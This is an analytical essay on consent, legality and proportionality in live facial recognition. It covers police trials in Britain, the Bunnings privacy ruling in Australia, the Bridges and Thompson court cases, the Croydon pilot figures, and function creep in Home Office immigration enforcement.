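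The hardest condition to meet is that her consent be unambiguous. A man who sits down in a barber's chair shows that he wants a haircut, because people rarely sit there for any other reason. The cleaner would have crossed the bridge even without the sign, so her crossing doesn't show whether she accepts the cameras. Under the board's full guidelines, too, walking into a marked area is not in itself the clear act that consent requires. She also can't easily withdraw, because the software has already computed her template by the time she objects, and she can avoid later scans only by giving up the route. Her crossing can't count as explicit consent, since she states nothing. Some of the people crossing with her are small children, who couldn't consent even if an officer asked them.

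Long before there were cameras, philosophers disputed whether being in a place implies consent. John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who merely travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

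Tomkovicz thinks that notice can sometimes stand in for consent, and proposes a test with four elements: a tradition of such searches, consistency in carrying them out, a way to revoke consent and, most importantly, a gain in public safety. Live face recognition does well on consistency, because the software checks everyone the same way, and the police would argue that it improves public safety, but it has little tradition behind it. People can revoke consent only if the sign is placed where they can read it before they enter the scanned area.

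If there were a second footbridge five minutes away, the police could treat the cleaner more fairly by putting a clear sign where the paths divide. She would then have a fair chance to avoid the camera. If she walks on, she may have agreed to be scanned, or she may be late or not have cared enough to read the sign. Good signs can help people avoid being scanned, but the police still can't tell who has consented.

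### What refusal has cost

The option to refuse scanning is worth something only if people can use it without getting into trouble. On 31 January 2019 the Met was running the last of its ten trials, outside Romford station in east London. The force had said that anyone who declined to be scanned would "not necessarily be viewed as suspicious". The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera* reported that a man who had seen the placards pulled the top of his jumper over the lower part of his face, put his head down and walked past. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, was monitoring the trial. She said that a plainclothes officer followed him, and that a group of officers then stopped him and demanded identification, which he produced. He swore at them and they fined him £90.

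According to the Met, officers stopped a man who was acting suspiciously, and he then became aggressive and made threats. A BBC crew filmed the incident. After the broadcast, Thompson (2019) reported in *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial* that the officers had issued a penalty notice for disorder. They therefore did not fine him for covering his face, although a quick reader of the Romford Recorder's *Man fined after covering his face during police technology trial* might think they did. Still, covering his face led to the stop, which led to the quarrel. The Met named no other suspicious conduct in its statement to The Independent.

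Observers saw officers stop several other people, including a student who had pulled up his hood, and the Met said officers had instructions to "use their judgment" about those who avoided the cameras. Big Brother Watch's *At Met Police facial recognition trial in Romford people stopped and searched* (2019) alleges that officers also searched people. These reports come mostly from campaigners on a single day, so they can't show how often officers stop or search people for avoiding the cameras.

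Avoidance is weak evidence of guilt. The Peterborough figures cover some 56,500 faces, with perhaps ten wanted people among them. If half of the wanted people hid their faces, and one in a hundred of everyone else did so because of the cold or because they object to the cameras, officers would see about 570 covered faces, only five of them belonging to wanted people. If they stopped them all, some 565 people would face a police check for using the choice the police had offered. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray, researchers at the University of Essex who observed six of the Met's trials, concluded in 2019 that treating avoidance as suspicious undermines informed consent.

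In France, a 2010 law forbids people to hide their faces in public, with some exceptions. A pedestrian there could commit an offence just by covering her face to avoid being scanned, regardless of how she behaved towards the police. Biometric Update's *Covering your face to avoid facial recognition could result in fines* discusses the Romford case alongside possible fines in France.

### The argument that nobody can consent

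The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019) that nobody can validly consent to face surveillance, even with better signs and more patient officers. They build on *Consentability*, in which the legal scholar Nancy Kim asks whether people can consent to a given activity at all. Kim looks for knowledge, voluntariness and a deliberate sign of agreement, and she demands more of each as the threat to a person's autonomy grows.

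Selinger and Hartzog think people can't know enough to judge the risk of a face scan. A passer-by would have to foresee who might obtain her face template, which databases they might match it with, and what later software might infer from it, and she can't replace her face if she guesses wrong. Kim's work also draws on evidence about the limits of human decision-making. The habit of agreeing to terms without reading them is a good example of those limits, and Hartzog admits to it in Northeastern University's *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?*.

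One objection is that people often consent to uncertain risks. Volunteers in a drug trial accept side effects that no one has yet discovered, and most people regard their consent as valid. Selinger and Hartzog could answer that a volunteer has a doctor with duties towards her and can stop taking the drug, whereas a face template may pass between organisations without the scanned person's knowledge. But then the problem is a lack of safeguards, which the law could require. If operators had to delete templates within a day and could not pass any on, a person could estimate the risk fairly well. Selinger and Hartzog doubt that the law will keep up, because technology tends to change faster than regulation, so much of the disagreement is about how far people should trust future lawmakers.

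They also argue that a person who consents gives away some of other people's privacy. Hartzog compares obscurity to a haystack that shrinks each time somebody clicks "I Agree", until those who refused can be identified by elimination. In an office of 500 staff where nobody has enrolled their face, a face that the camera can't match could belong to any of them. Once 480 have enrolled, it belongs to one of the 20 who refused, and checking the rota may leave only one.

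This works because the employer has a list of staff. An unmatched face in a town square could be almost anyone's, because nobody has a list of everyone who might cross it. The haystack argument is therefore strongest in closed places, where consent otherwise seems easiest to get. For open streets, Hartzog relies more on the worry behind *Privacy Nicks*, that people get used to surveillance. He argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even harmless-looking uses encourage this, and that only a ban is an adequate response.

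However, harm to others doesn't show that consent is invalid. A farmer can validly agree to sell a field to a builder even if the neighbours lose their view, though their loss is a reason to have planning laws. Selinger and Hartzog partly anticipate this, since they hold that face surveillance would conflict with collective interests even if individual consent to it were valid. Read that way, their collective argument requires only the claim that one person's permission can't settle a question that affects everybody, and they could make it without calling face surveillance "inconsentable".

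Some companies argue that consent should not be required because asking every stranger is hopeless. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an American trade association for online businesses, pointed out that anyone may take photographs in public. If a photographer later wants to run face recognition on a picture, he asked, "Are they going to chase someone down the street" with a form? NetChoice's *Who Owns Your Face?* reproduces the interview, in which he added that the association had no position on the issue. Hartzog agrees with Szabo that asking every stranger is hopeless, but concludes that the scan should not be allowed.

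As a way between these positions, Kyi and Berjon (2026) propose in *From Clicks to Consensus* that assemblies of people decide about data together, because one user's data is often linked to another's and the harms often fall on whole communities. An article in XRDS (2020), a computing magazine for students, argues instead for collective refusal and cites the campaigns against police face surveillance. An assembly for a street would first have to settle who belongs to it, since commuters and tourists pass the camera as well as residents. Like an opinion poll, an assembly can give a decision some legitimacy, but the people it outvotes still haven't consented.

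### Lanes, gates and offices

The best objection to the inconsentability argument is that some operators do ask people individually. For example, an airline passenger enrols at home, reads what the airline will do with her photograph, ticks a box and then steps up to a camera at the gate. If she changes her mind, she can show her boarding pass to staff instead. According to the OAIC's guide, consent is most likely to work where an organisation can reach people before they arrive, through bookings or memberships.

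Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe*, studied seven schemes of this sort at places such as airports, stadiums and schools. Nearly all such deployments in Europe relied on consent or were in some sense voluntary. Consent was not valid in the schools, because pupils depend on their school and can hardly refuse freely. These included high schools in southern France and one in Skellefteå, Sweden, that tried the technology for taking attendance. Where consent was valid, people had another way in that was as available and as effective as the camera. A trial at a football stadium in Molenbeek, in Brussels, for example, kept gates without biometrics. The same condition applies at work, where consent to a biometric entry system is free only if people have an alternative, according to a summary of the European guidelines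 by Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment lawyers.

Offering an alternative to face recognition is easier than keeping it equally good. Say an airport handles 1,000 passengers an hour at ten staffed desks, and 800 of them switch to face recognition. If the airport keeps two desks, the other 200 wait as long as before. If it keeps one, they wait roughly twice as long. Each passenger who enrols makes it a little easier for the airport to cut that desk, so individual decisions to consent can together lengthen the wait for those who decline. A regulator can measure these longer waits and forbid them.

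Selinger and Hartzog extend their scepticism to verification, and they have some evidence that companies offer choices carelessly. Hartzog's *Why You Can't Really Consent to Facebook's Facial Recognition* reports that some users still didn't have Facebook's setting for opting out of face recognition nearly a year and a half after it was introduced. But a gate that compares a traveller with the photograph in her own passport, and then deletes both images, involves few unknowns. Calling her consent invalid seems too strong, even if people worry about getting used to such scans.

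### When the camera sees the other queue

The case for opt-in schemes weakens when cameras also capture people who never enrolled. Suppose 3,000 of a stadium's 20,000 spectators have signed up for entry by face, and a camera covers a shared entrance. The software can't tell who has signed up until it has compared the faces, so it computes a template for all 20,000, including the 17,000 who have not consented.

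The EDPB's full guidelines give the example of a hotel whose camera alerts the manager when it recognises a VIP guest. The VIPs have all given explicit consent, but the scheme is unlawful unless every other guest the camera checks has consented too. Christakis and colleagues treat it as a rule that operators should not process the data of people who haven't agreed.

Engineers can limit face recognition to people who choose to use it. They can put the camera inside a narrow gantry that only enrolled people enter, or have it start when somebody presses a button. They can ask for a ticket first and compare the face only with the one linked to that ticket, which turns identification into verification. They can also set the software to ignore faces beyond arm's length, so that it detects people queuing behind but computes no templates from their faces. All these methods make people stop or line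 up, which removes the main advantage of a shared entrance that people can walk straight through.

Some people will still be scanned without having agreed to it, such as a child on her father's shoulders or a man who takes the wrong lane. The German number plate ruling offers a sensible way to treat them, because it distinguished data that equipment picks up by accident from data that the authorities collect on purpose. A gantry scans the man in the wrong lane by accident, but the camera over the shared entrance scans the 17,000 on purpose, because it can find members only by checking everyone.

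An operator may argue that it needs consent only to store the members' photographs, because it deletes everyone else's scans instantly. This implies that the check itself needs no consent, a claim that European and Australian regulators reject. A register of objectors would not help either, because the camera could skip an objector only by recognising her. She would have to provide a photograph of her face and have the camera scan her each time she passed.

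### The Bunnings case

Bunnings, an Australian chain of hardware shops, scanned people's faces without asking for their consent. It ran a pilot in November 2018 and then extended the system, which covered 62 stores in Victoria and New South Wales by 30 November 2021. (Sparke Helmore's *Facial recognition practices found to breach the Privacy Act* gives the dates.) The software used CCTV footage to compare the face of every person who came in with images of people the company had registered earlier. Within a few milliseconds, it deleted the faces that matched nobody.

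In 2022 the consumer group CHOICE revealed that Bunnings, Kmart and a third retailer were scanning customers, largely without their knowledge. According to CHOICE's *OAIC finding against Bunnings*, there was a backlash, and Bunnings and Kmart both halted their systems that July, when the regulator began to investigate. MinterEllison's *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach* summarises CHOICE's complaint, which was partly that small signs in the shops and a privacy policy on a website were not enough to obtain implied consent.

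Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, agreed in a decision dated 29 October 2024. According to the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, she found that Bunnings had collected sensitive information from probably hundreds of thousands of people without their consent, had not taken reasonable steps to tell them, had left required information out of its privacy policy and lacked proper procedures. She called face recognition the "most intrusive option" open to the company. In *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, Kind argued that a system built to spot repeat offenders addressed only a small portion of the threats in the stores, and that a mask could defeat it.

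She also wrote there that open notice would let customers choose whether to use a shop, knowing about the cameras. Many shoppers do have that choice, more so than the cleaner on her bridge. But a customer who reads a sign and goes in to buy screws has not shown that she agrees to be scanned. The OAIC's later guide accordingly states that a sign alone will not generally establish consent to face recognition, and that organisations should generally not infer consent to biometric collection from conduct. It confines opt-outs to very limited circumstances.

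Bunnings applied to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can set aside official decisions. The tribunal heard the case in October 2025 and ruled on 4 February 2026, agreeing with Kind on most points. It held that collection has no minimum duration, so holding an image in a computer's working memory for milliseconds counts. It also found that Bunnings had failed to give customers proper notice and should have carried out a formal, documented assessment of the privacy risks.

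The tribunal disagreed with her about consent, though it did not find that customers had given any. Australian law allows an organisation to collect sensitive information without consent in a few situations. In one, the organisation reasonably believes that collecting it is necessary to lessen a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and asking for consent is unreasonable or impracticable. In another, it has reason to suspect unlawful activity and reasonably believes that it needs the information to take appropriate action. Bunnings faced both threats to safety and unlawful activity. Its records showed that staff in a store met threats or abuse at least every two to three days, much of it from repeat offenders. The stores were large, customers could drive into them, and the shelves held axes and screwdrivers. Both sides agreed that Bunnings could not practicably have asked every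 customer. The tribunal concluded that the company could use the system for the limited purpose of fighting serious crime and protecting the people in its stores.

The ruling divides people over what should happen when nobody can ask passers-by for consent. Selinger and Hartzog see the impossibility of consent as a reason to forbid scanning. Under the Australian rule on serious threats, it is one of the conditions for allowing a scan. The Australian rule on unlawful activity doesn't require an organisation to show that asking for consent was impracticable.

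Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, objects that consent becomes "symbolic rather than operative". She argues that consent remains in the law, but a company can override it by relying on its own staff's account of the risk, regardless of what the scanned customers want. She expects the same reasoning to reach workplaces and schools. She is right that customers' wishes played no part in the outcome, but she goes too far in claiming that staff testimony is all a company will need. The company's belief must be one that a reasonable person would form from the facts, and the tribunal also weighed incident records, expert evidence and the layout of the stores.

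Kind did not appeal. She called the ruling "a useful case study, rather than a green light", and on 29 July 2026 the OAIC published its updated guide, in which it advises retailers to judge each site on its own facts. Kind had also ruled against Kmart in August 2025, over scanning meant to catch refund fraud. The tribunal is still reviewing that decision, with hearings due in early 2027 according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* (2026). The case should show whether a shop can scan customers without their consent when its main aim is to prevent refund fraud.

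## Scanning without consent: legal basis, necessity and proportionality

British police, like Bunnings, rely on legal exceptions to consent. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a force may process personal data if the person agrees or if its law enforcement work requires it. The rule for biometric data is stricter. Without consent, the processing must be "strictly necessary", and the force must meet one of a list of further conditions and have a policy document in place. Human rights law adds other tests, and the courts decided the two leading English cases mostly on those.

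### The order of the tests

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998, protects private life. The protection isn't absolute, and judges take the questions in this order:

1. Does the practice interfere with private life at all?
2. Is the interference "in accordance with the law"? It needs some basis in domestic law, and the rules must be public and clear enough for people to foresee roughly when officials may use the power.
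3. Does it serve one of the aims that Article 8 lists, such as public safety or the prevention of crime?
4. Is it "necessary in a democratic society"?

Judges decide whether scanning is proportionate using a test from a 2013 Supreme Court case about an Iranian bank. They ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a basic right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked well enough, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community.

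A practice can be lawful in the sense of having clear, foreseeable rules and still be disproportionate. If Parliament ordered cameras on every corner to record each pedestrian's name and movements for life, everybody could read the Act and foresee what would happen, but hardly any judge would call it a fair balance. A practice can also be proportionate but fail the test of legality. If a sergeant with no written rules scanned one bus station for one afternoon to find a missing child, the scan may well be proportionate, but it would fail on legality because only the sergeant's judgement determined when to scan and for whom. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, quote the Supreme Court judge Lord Hughes, who called legality a "prior test". Passing it makes it possible for an interference to be proportionate, but doesn't settle whether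 it is.

### Bridges and the missing rules

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over two days in the force's trial of live face recognition. The Court of Appeal set out the facts in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). On 21 December 2017, a police van scanned Queen Street, a busy shopping street, for eight hours. The watchlists held 919 people, of whom 382 were wanted on warrants and 536 were, in effect, everybody the force suspected of a crime in its area. There were ten alerts, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. Bridges said he came within ten feet of the van without having seen a sign. On 27 March 2018, the cameras covered the entrance to a defence trade fair, and Bridges was again nearby. The system identified one person on the watchlist, who had made a bomb threat against the event the year before,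 and officers arrested nobody.

Two High Court judges first heard the case in 2019. They held that a police photograph of somebody in a public place would not have interfered with private life, but that even this brief processing did, because software extracted information that uniquely identifies a person and compared it with a list. They still ruled for the police on every ground.

The Court of Appeal kept the finding of interference but ruled that the force's rules were too loose to count as law. The judges found that the rules did not adequately limit who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could be used. The force's documents allowed watchlists to include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required", a category that could cover anyone who interested the police. On location, the force could point only to a statement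 that it had used the cameras at "all event types", from music and sport to indoor arenas. The judges said this described past use and did not limit future use. For instance, the force had no rule that officers must have reasonable grounds to expect people on the watchlist to be at the location.

How precise the rules must be depends on how intrusive the method is. The judges placed live recognition between two earlier cases, one about police notes on a peaceful protester and the other about storing the DNA and fingerprints of unconvicted people. They treated it as more serious than photography or CCTV because the technology was new and automated, the data was legally sensitive, and most of the people scanned were of no interest to the police.

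The judges had already found the practice unlawful, so they did not need to consider proportionality. They did so because both sides had argued it, and on this point they sided with the police. Bridges's lawyer wanted them to count the effect on everyone who had passed the cameras. They answered that the effect on each person was negligible and "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

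The most disputable step in the judgment is the refusal to add up the small intrusions on everyone scanned. A bank clerk who takes a penny from each of a million accounts harms no customer noticeably, but he has stolen £10,000. The judges could reply that the clerk keeps the pennies, whereas nobody accumulates anything from a million deleted templates. Even so, they counted the benefits to the whole community but only the intrusion on Bridges, which makes it very hard for a claimant to win. Bridges had challenged particular operations, and the judges accepted that in a challenge to a general policy it may be right to weigh the effect on everyone.

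The judges also barely addressed necessity. Bridges's lawyer made no submissions on whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. The ICO argued that the scans were not "strictly necessary" under the Data Protection Act, but the judges held that they could not consider this because it fell outside the appeal.

Bridges won on two further grounds. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate, and it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no bias because 98.5 per cent of the false alerts involved white people. The judges said this figure meant little without knowing the ethnic mix of everyone scanned, which nobody could check because the system had deleted the other faces. Deletion protects passers-by but prevents the police from measuring bias in the street, so they have to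 test for it separately.

### Thompson and the Met's policy

Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. The software matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers stopped Thompson and questioned him, although they doubted that he was the wanted man. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, and a passport photograph on his phone eventually confirmed who he was. Big Brother Watch says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that the Met later paid him a settlement.

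Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch sued in May 2024, and in September the Met adopted a new policy. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the change, though the force had decided on a review in March. The claimants then challenged the new policy, under which the Met may scan in only three situations:

- In a crime hotspot, or in a place where missing people are likely to be.
- To protect critical national infrastructure, or a public event if there is intelligence of a likely threat to safety. The Met scanned at Heathrow in November 2025 and at the Notting Hill Carnival that August on this basis.
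- Where specific intelligence suggests that a person eligible for the watchlist is likely to be at a location.

A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. To find hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each one on how many crimes occurred over three years, how harmful they were and how many days they occurred on, and adjusts the score for neighbouring hexagons. Officers may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot.

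The definition ranks places against one another, so some places in every command will qualify however safe they are. If crime halved everywhere, the same hexagons would still be hotspots. Because a place can qualify by either its crime rate or its trend, more than a quarter of places can be hotspots. If rate and trend were unrelated, about 44 per cent of places ($1 - 0.75^2$) would be in the top quarter on at least one.

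Martin Utley, a mathematician who gave evidence for the claimants, estimated that 47 per cent of London could count as a hotspot, or 85 per cent with access routes. Counting only roads and paths, he put the total at 62 per cent. The Met answered that hotspots cover 25 per cent of London, and that only 7.6 per cent of the city is both in a hotspot and physically suitable for cameras. The Met's 7.6 per cent is a share of all London, including its gardens, buildings and river, whereas Utley's 62 per cent is a share of the streets. On the Met's figures, about 30 per cent of hotspot land can hold cameras. If the same is true elsewhere, roughly a quarter of London's usable street space lies in hotspots, before adding the access routes, and that share is more relevant to someone on foot than the 7.6 per cent.

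The judges thought none of these figures mattered and refused to admit Utley's evidence. In their view, legality depends on whether rules constrain officials, not on how large an area the rules cover, so a policy could be lawful across most of a city or unlawful on a few streets. This follows because courts consider legality before proportionality. The extent of the scanning bears mainly on proportionality, which the claimants had chosen not to argue.

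### Why the claim failed

On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim. The question was whether the policy let officers make arbitrary decisions, on a whim. The claimants objected that officers could use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot. The judges read this as the force's accumulated knowledge, applied to a specific test, rather than one officer's hunch. They also relied on how the rules work together. An officer must apply in writing, name the types of offence that make the place a hotspot, and build much of the watchlist around those offences. A senior officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would do, and must consider whether the cameras would be near a clinic, school or place of worship and whether they might keep people away from a protest.

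The proportionality rules include practical guidance, such as a list of sensitive places, so the judges were right to reject the claimants' lawyer's argument that they merely restate the law. But the police apply these rules to themselves. The judges looked at a blank copy of the application form, and they did not rule on whether officers had filled in any actual form properly, because the claim concerned the policy and not its use.

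The judges' reasoning is weaker on the length of watchlists. The Met may list people wanted by the courts, people suspected of serious crimes and certain supervised offenders wherever in London it scans. The judges saw no problem with this, because once a list can find some people, adding others means "no more or less intrusion" for innocent passers-by. A longer list doesn't change the scan, but it does produce more false alerts. Their judgment includes the National Physical Laboratory's finding that, at a threshold of 0.6, about one face in 60,000 produced a false alert with 1,000 names on the list, and one in 6,000 with 10,000 names. The Met has since raised its threshold to 0.64 and now has far fewer false alerts, so the practical effect is small.

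### What the claimants did not argue

The claimants expressly raised no issue of proportionality. They made no claim under the equality duty on which Bridges had won, and the judges found that their lawyer had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination in the choice of places. William Page, a legal academic, called this a missed opportunity on the media law blog Inforrm and pointed out that the judges never examined whether the categories of offence were necessary.

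The Met's records show watchlists of identical size at different places, and the judges accepted that the force may have used the same list twice. That would be hard to reconcile with its practice of compiling a separate list for each operation, but the judges held that it concerned how officers use the policy, not whether the policy is lawful. They also declined to consider a future network of permanent cameras, which they called speculation.

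Thompson said after the ruling that he intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the case. An appeal on the same grounds would decide only whether the rules are clear enough. A claimant who wanted judges to decide whether the scanning itself is proportionate would have to bring a different case. That claimant could cite the Met's own policy, under which a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. The Court of Appeal did not apply that principle in Bridges.

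### Is it necessary? The Croydon figures

Whether live scanning is necessary depends on how its results compare with what the police could have achieved without it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in Thompson's case, had a statistician analyse 130 Met deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. Together they scanned 1.7 million people, and the average watchlist held 15,537 names. On average, a deployment identified 0.06 per cent of the people on its list, or about nine. The police can have had little reason to expect most of the others to be there. They could reply that adding a name takes little effort, and that finding nine wanted people in one session is a good result.

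The Met's case for the benefits now relies heavily on a pilot in Croydon, south London, where it mounted cameras on lampposts and similar fixtures at either end of the high street instead of using vans. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, officers ran 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past, and officers made 173 arrests, with one false alert. That is about one arrest per 2,700 passes, better than the Met's rate of one in 3,500 across 2025 and far better than Peterborough's.

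Some of the arrests support the claim of necessity well. One woman had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. Another person had no fixed address, so officers couldn't visit him at home. But arrests alone don't show that other methods would have failed. A man stopped on suspicion of breaching his conditions as a sex offender had an address in Croydon itself. If the police knew that address beforehand, they would need to explain why visiting him there would not have worked. For each arrest, the useful facts would be how long the person had been wanted, what officers had already tried and what happened in court.

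The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the same months a year earlier, and that violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. Its national lead for the technology presented these results as a sign of the technology's power. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) reported more cautiously that the pilot had "coincided with" the fall.

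Comparing one place before and after can't separate the cameras from everything else that changed. The usual remedy is to subtract the change in a similar area that had no cameras:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \Delta_{\text{Croydon}} - \Delta_{\text{comparison}}$$

If crime in comparable town centres without cameras fell by 8 per cent over the same months, the estimated effect in Croydon shrinks from 10.5 to 2.5 percentage points. If it fell by 12 per cent, crime fell less in Croydon than in places without cameras. The Met's announcement includes no comparison area, so either is possible, and the real effect could also be larger than 10.5 per cent.

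There are other reasons for caution. The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a hotspot, and places chosen when crime is high tend to improve even without intervention, though the three-year scoring reduces this problem. Crime may also have moved a few streets away. The percentages are also hard to judge without counts. If violence against women and girls fell from 100 offences to 79, a fall that large would occur about once in 17 tries with no change in the underlying risk. Chance would be a very poor explanation for a fall from 1,000 to 790.

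The cameras also ran for only about 100 hours, or just over 2 per cent of the six months, based on 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes. Any effect on the total must therefore have come mostly from the hours when they were off. That could happen if the people arrested had been committing many offences, or if offenders stayed away because they didn't know when the cameras were running. But officers were on the street throughout each operation, and they may have deterred crime without the software.

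A controlled trial could distinguish between these explanations, and the Met has already mapped the hotspots it would need. The force could take 40 similar hotspots and choose 20 at random for face recognition. The other 20 would get the same number of officers for the same hours, with photographs of local suspects but no cameras. Comparing arrests and crime in both groups, and in the surrounding streets, would show what the software adds. The trial would also address whether officers without cameras, the obvious less intrusive measure, could achieve the same results, a question that neither Bridges nor Thompson's lawyers put to the judges.

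### Whether a majority can agree for everyone

Supporters of the cameras can also point to public opinion. The Met cited "local support" as a reason for choosing Croydon, according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026). Local MPs who backed the technology included the policing minister and her Conservative opponent, and the mayor praised the pilot in the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon*. Nationally, the Home Office surveyed 3,920 adults, and its consultation reported that two in three people supported police use of face recognition.

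With a sample of that size, chance alone would shift a national percentage by less than two points. It is less clear what people meant by their answer. "Police use of face recognition" covers using a CCTV still to identify a murderer, and someone who approves of that may not want a van scanning faces on the high street. Support for the technology in general is therefore weak evidence of support for live scanning, and even weaker evidence of support for scanning to find people who missed a court date.

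Polls, elections and assembly votes don't establish the consent of the minority, but a majority can still authorise things that bind them, such as taxes and speed limits. Few people think this makes taxation wrong, but most would think it wrong for a majority to vote for compulsory blood donation. A face scan falls somewhere between the two. It takes nothing from the body and causes no delay, but it uses a feature that people can't leave at home.

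Article 8 requires an interference to have a basis in law, which gives elected lawmakers a say, and also to be necessary in a democratic society. The second condition would be pointless if a parliamentary majority's approval were enough.

In England, Parliament has not yet specifically authorised live face recognition, though the government plans a statute. The police rely on their common law duty to prevent and detect crime and on general legislation, and the Met has written its own detailed policy. Police need specific statutory powers to take fingerprints or DNA without consent because those methods are physically intrusive. The High Court held in Bridges that face recognition is not, so common law powers were enough. But the lack of physical contact also lets police collect faces on a mass scale without people's cooperation or knowledge, which the Court of Appeal named as a significant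 difference from fingerprinting.

The more serious objection to relying on a majority is that its members may not be the people most affected. Speed limits apply to nearly every driver, but the Met sends its cameras to hotspots. Suppose one adult in ten regularly walks past them. If only 12 per cent of those people supported live scanning and 72 per cent of everyone else did, a national survey would still find 66 per cent in favour. Breaking down the results by group would only partly solve this. Black people make up about 4 per cent of the population of England and Wales, so a sample of 3,920 that mirrored the population would include about 160 of them, and chance alone could move their result by eight points either way.

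Inside Croydon reports that campaigners asked why the Met had picked a borough for face recognition where 22.6 per cent of residents are Black, compared with 13.5 per cent across London. The Met cited local support and said Croydon is a crime hotspot. Even if it is, Black Londoners may still be more exposed to scanning than others, and the risk of a mistaken stop rises with the number of scans. But people who live in hotspots are also more likely to be victims of the crimes the police are trying to prevent, and some of them may want the cameras more than anyone else does. A national survey can't show whether support for the cameras or concern about them is more common among these residents. To find out, the Home Office would have to survey people who regularly use streets like Croydon's, and report separately the answers of people whom officers had stopped and people who had been victims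 of crime there.

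## Wider use over time: function creep

Police may widen their use of face recognition over time, which critics call function creep. Someone who approves of police using a camera van to look for violent men may later find that they also use it to look for people whose visas have expired, or that permanent cameras have replaced it. If the Home Office surveyed people who regularly walk past Croydon's cameras, it would learn what they think of how police use the cameras now, but that use could change before the results came out.

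### Reusing data and extending a system

People often use "function creep" loosely, for any unwelcome new use of personal data. In a 2006 taxonomy of privacy harms, the American law professor Daniel Solove used the term "secondary use" for cases where an organisation collects information for one purpose and uses it for an unrelated one without the person's consent. He thought this harmed people even if nothing worse followed, because they could no longer tell what would happen to the information they disclosed. He also warned that people easily misread information outside its original setting.

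Purpose limitation is the legal rule that bars much secondary use. Under the GDPR, an organisation must specify its purpose when it collects data and may not then use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, it has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect people. British police work under a looser version, which lets them use data from one investigation for any other law enforcement purpose if the law authorises the new use and it is necessary and proportionate. A photograph that officers took after a shoplifting arrest in 2019 can therefore go on a watchlist in 2026.

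Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, argued in 2021 that function creep differs from ordinary innovation because it changes what a system is for without people recognising that they need to discuss the change.

Secondary use and expansion can happen separately. A council that films a square to deter fights might lend a week of footage to a planner who wants to count cyclists. This is a secondary use, but the camera system has not grown. If the police start parking their van in a second town, the system has grown, though nobody has reused old data. For passers-by, live recognition mostly raises the problem of expansion. If police do delete unmatched faces at once, they have nothing left to reuse, so purpose limitation does little for the people they scan, however many streets the cameras cover.

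Brey (2004), in *Ethical Aspects of Facial Recognition Systems in Public Places*, describes four ways in which such a system can widen:

- The operator adds new groups to the database, such as petty offenders or political activists.
- The operator finds a new purpose for it, such as following people over long distances.
- New users get access, such as an intelligence agency that asks a police force for help.
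- The system moves to a new kind of place.

The philosopher Brey took the term "function creep" from a report by John Woodward, who supported the technology. Brey was writing mainly about Tampa, Florida, where police added face recognition in 2001 to street cameras that had been up since 1998. The use of a system can also widen when it becomes permanent, because it then scans the same people against the same list far more often.

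### From deportation orders to visa conditions

Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people with no right to be in Britain, has rewritten its rules for live face recognition several times since October 2025. It began with what its *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document V1.0 External* calls a time-limited proof of concept at a port. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports* reported that only people under deportation orders could be on the watchlist then. By February, when it issued its *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), the unit had added people wanted on warrants. Version 2.3, published on 8 October, also covers administrative enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). The new categories and places in the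 table come from Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026).

| Date of documents | Who could be on the watchlist | Where |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | People under deportation orders | One port, for a limited time |
| February 2026 | Also people wanted on warrants for immigration-related crimes | A specified port or ports |
| October 2026 | Also people liable to immigration detention, or who broke their conditions of entry or stay | Transport hubs and events that draw large crowds |

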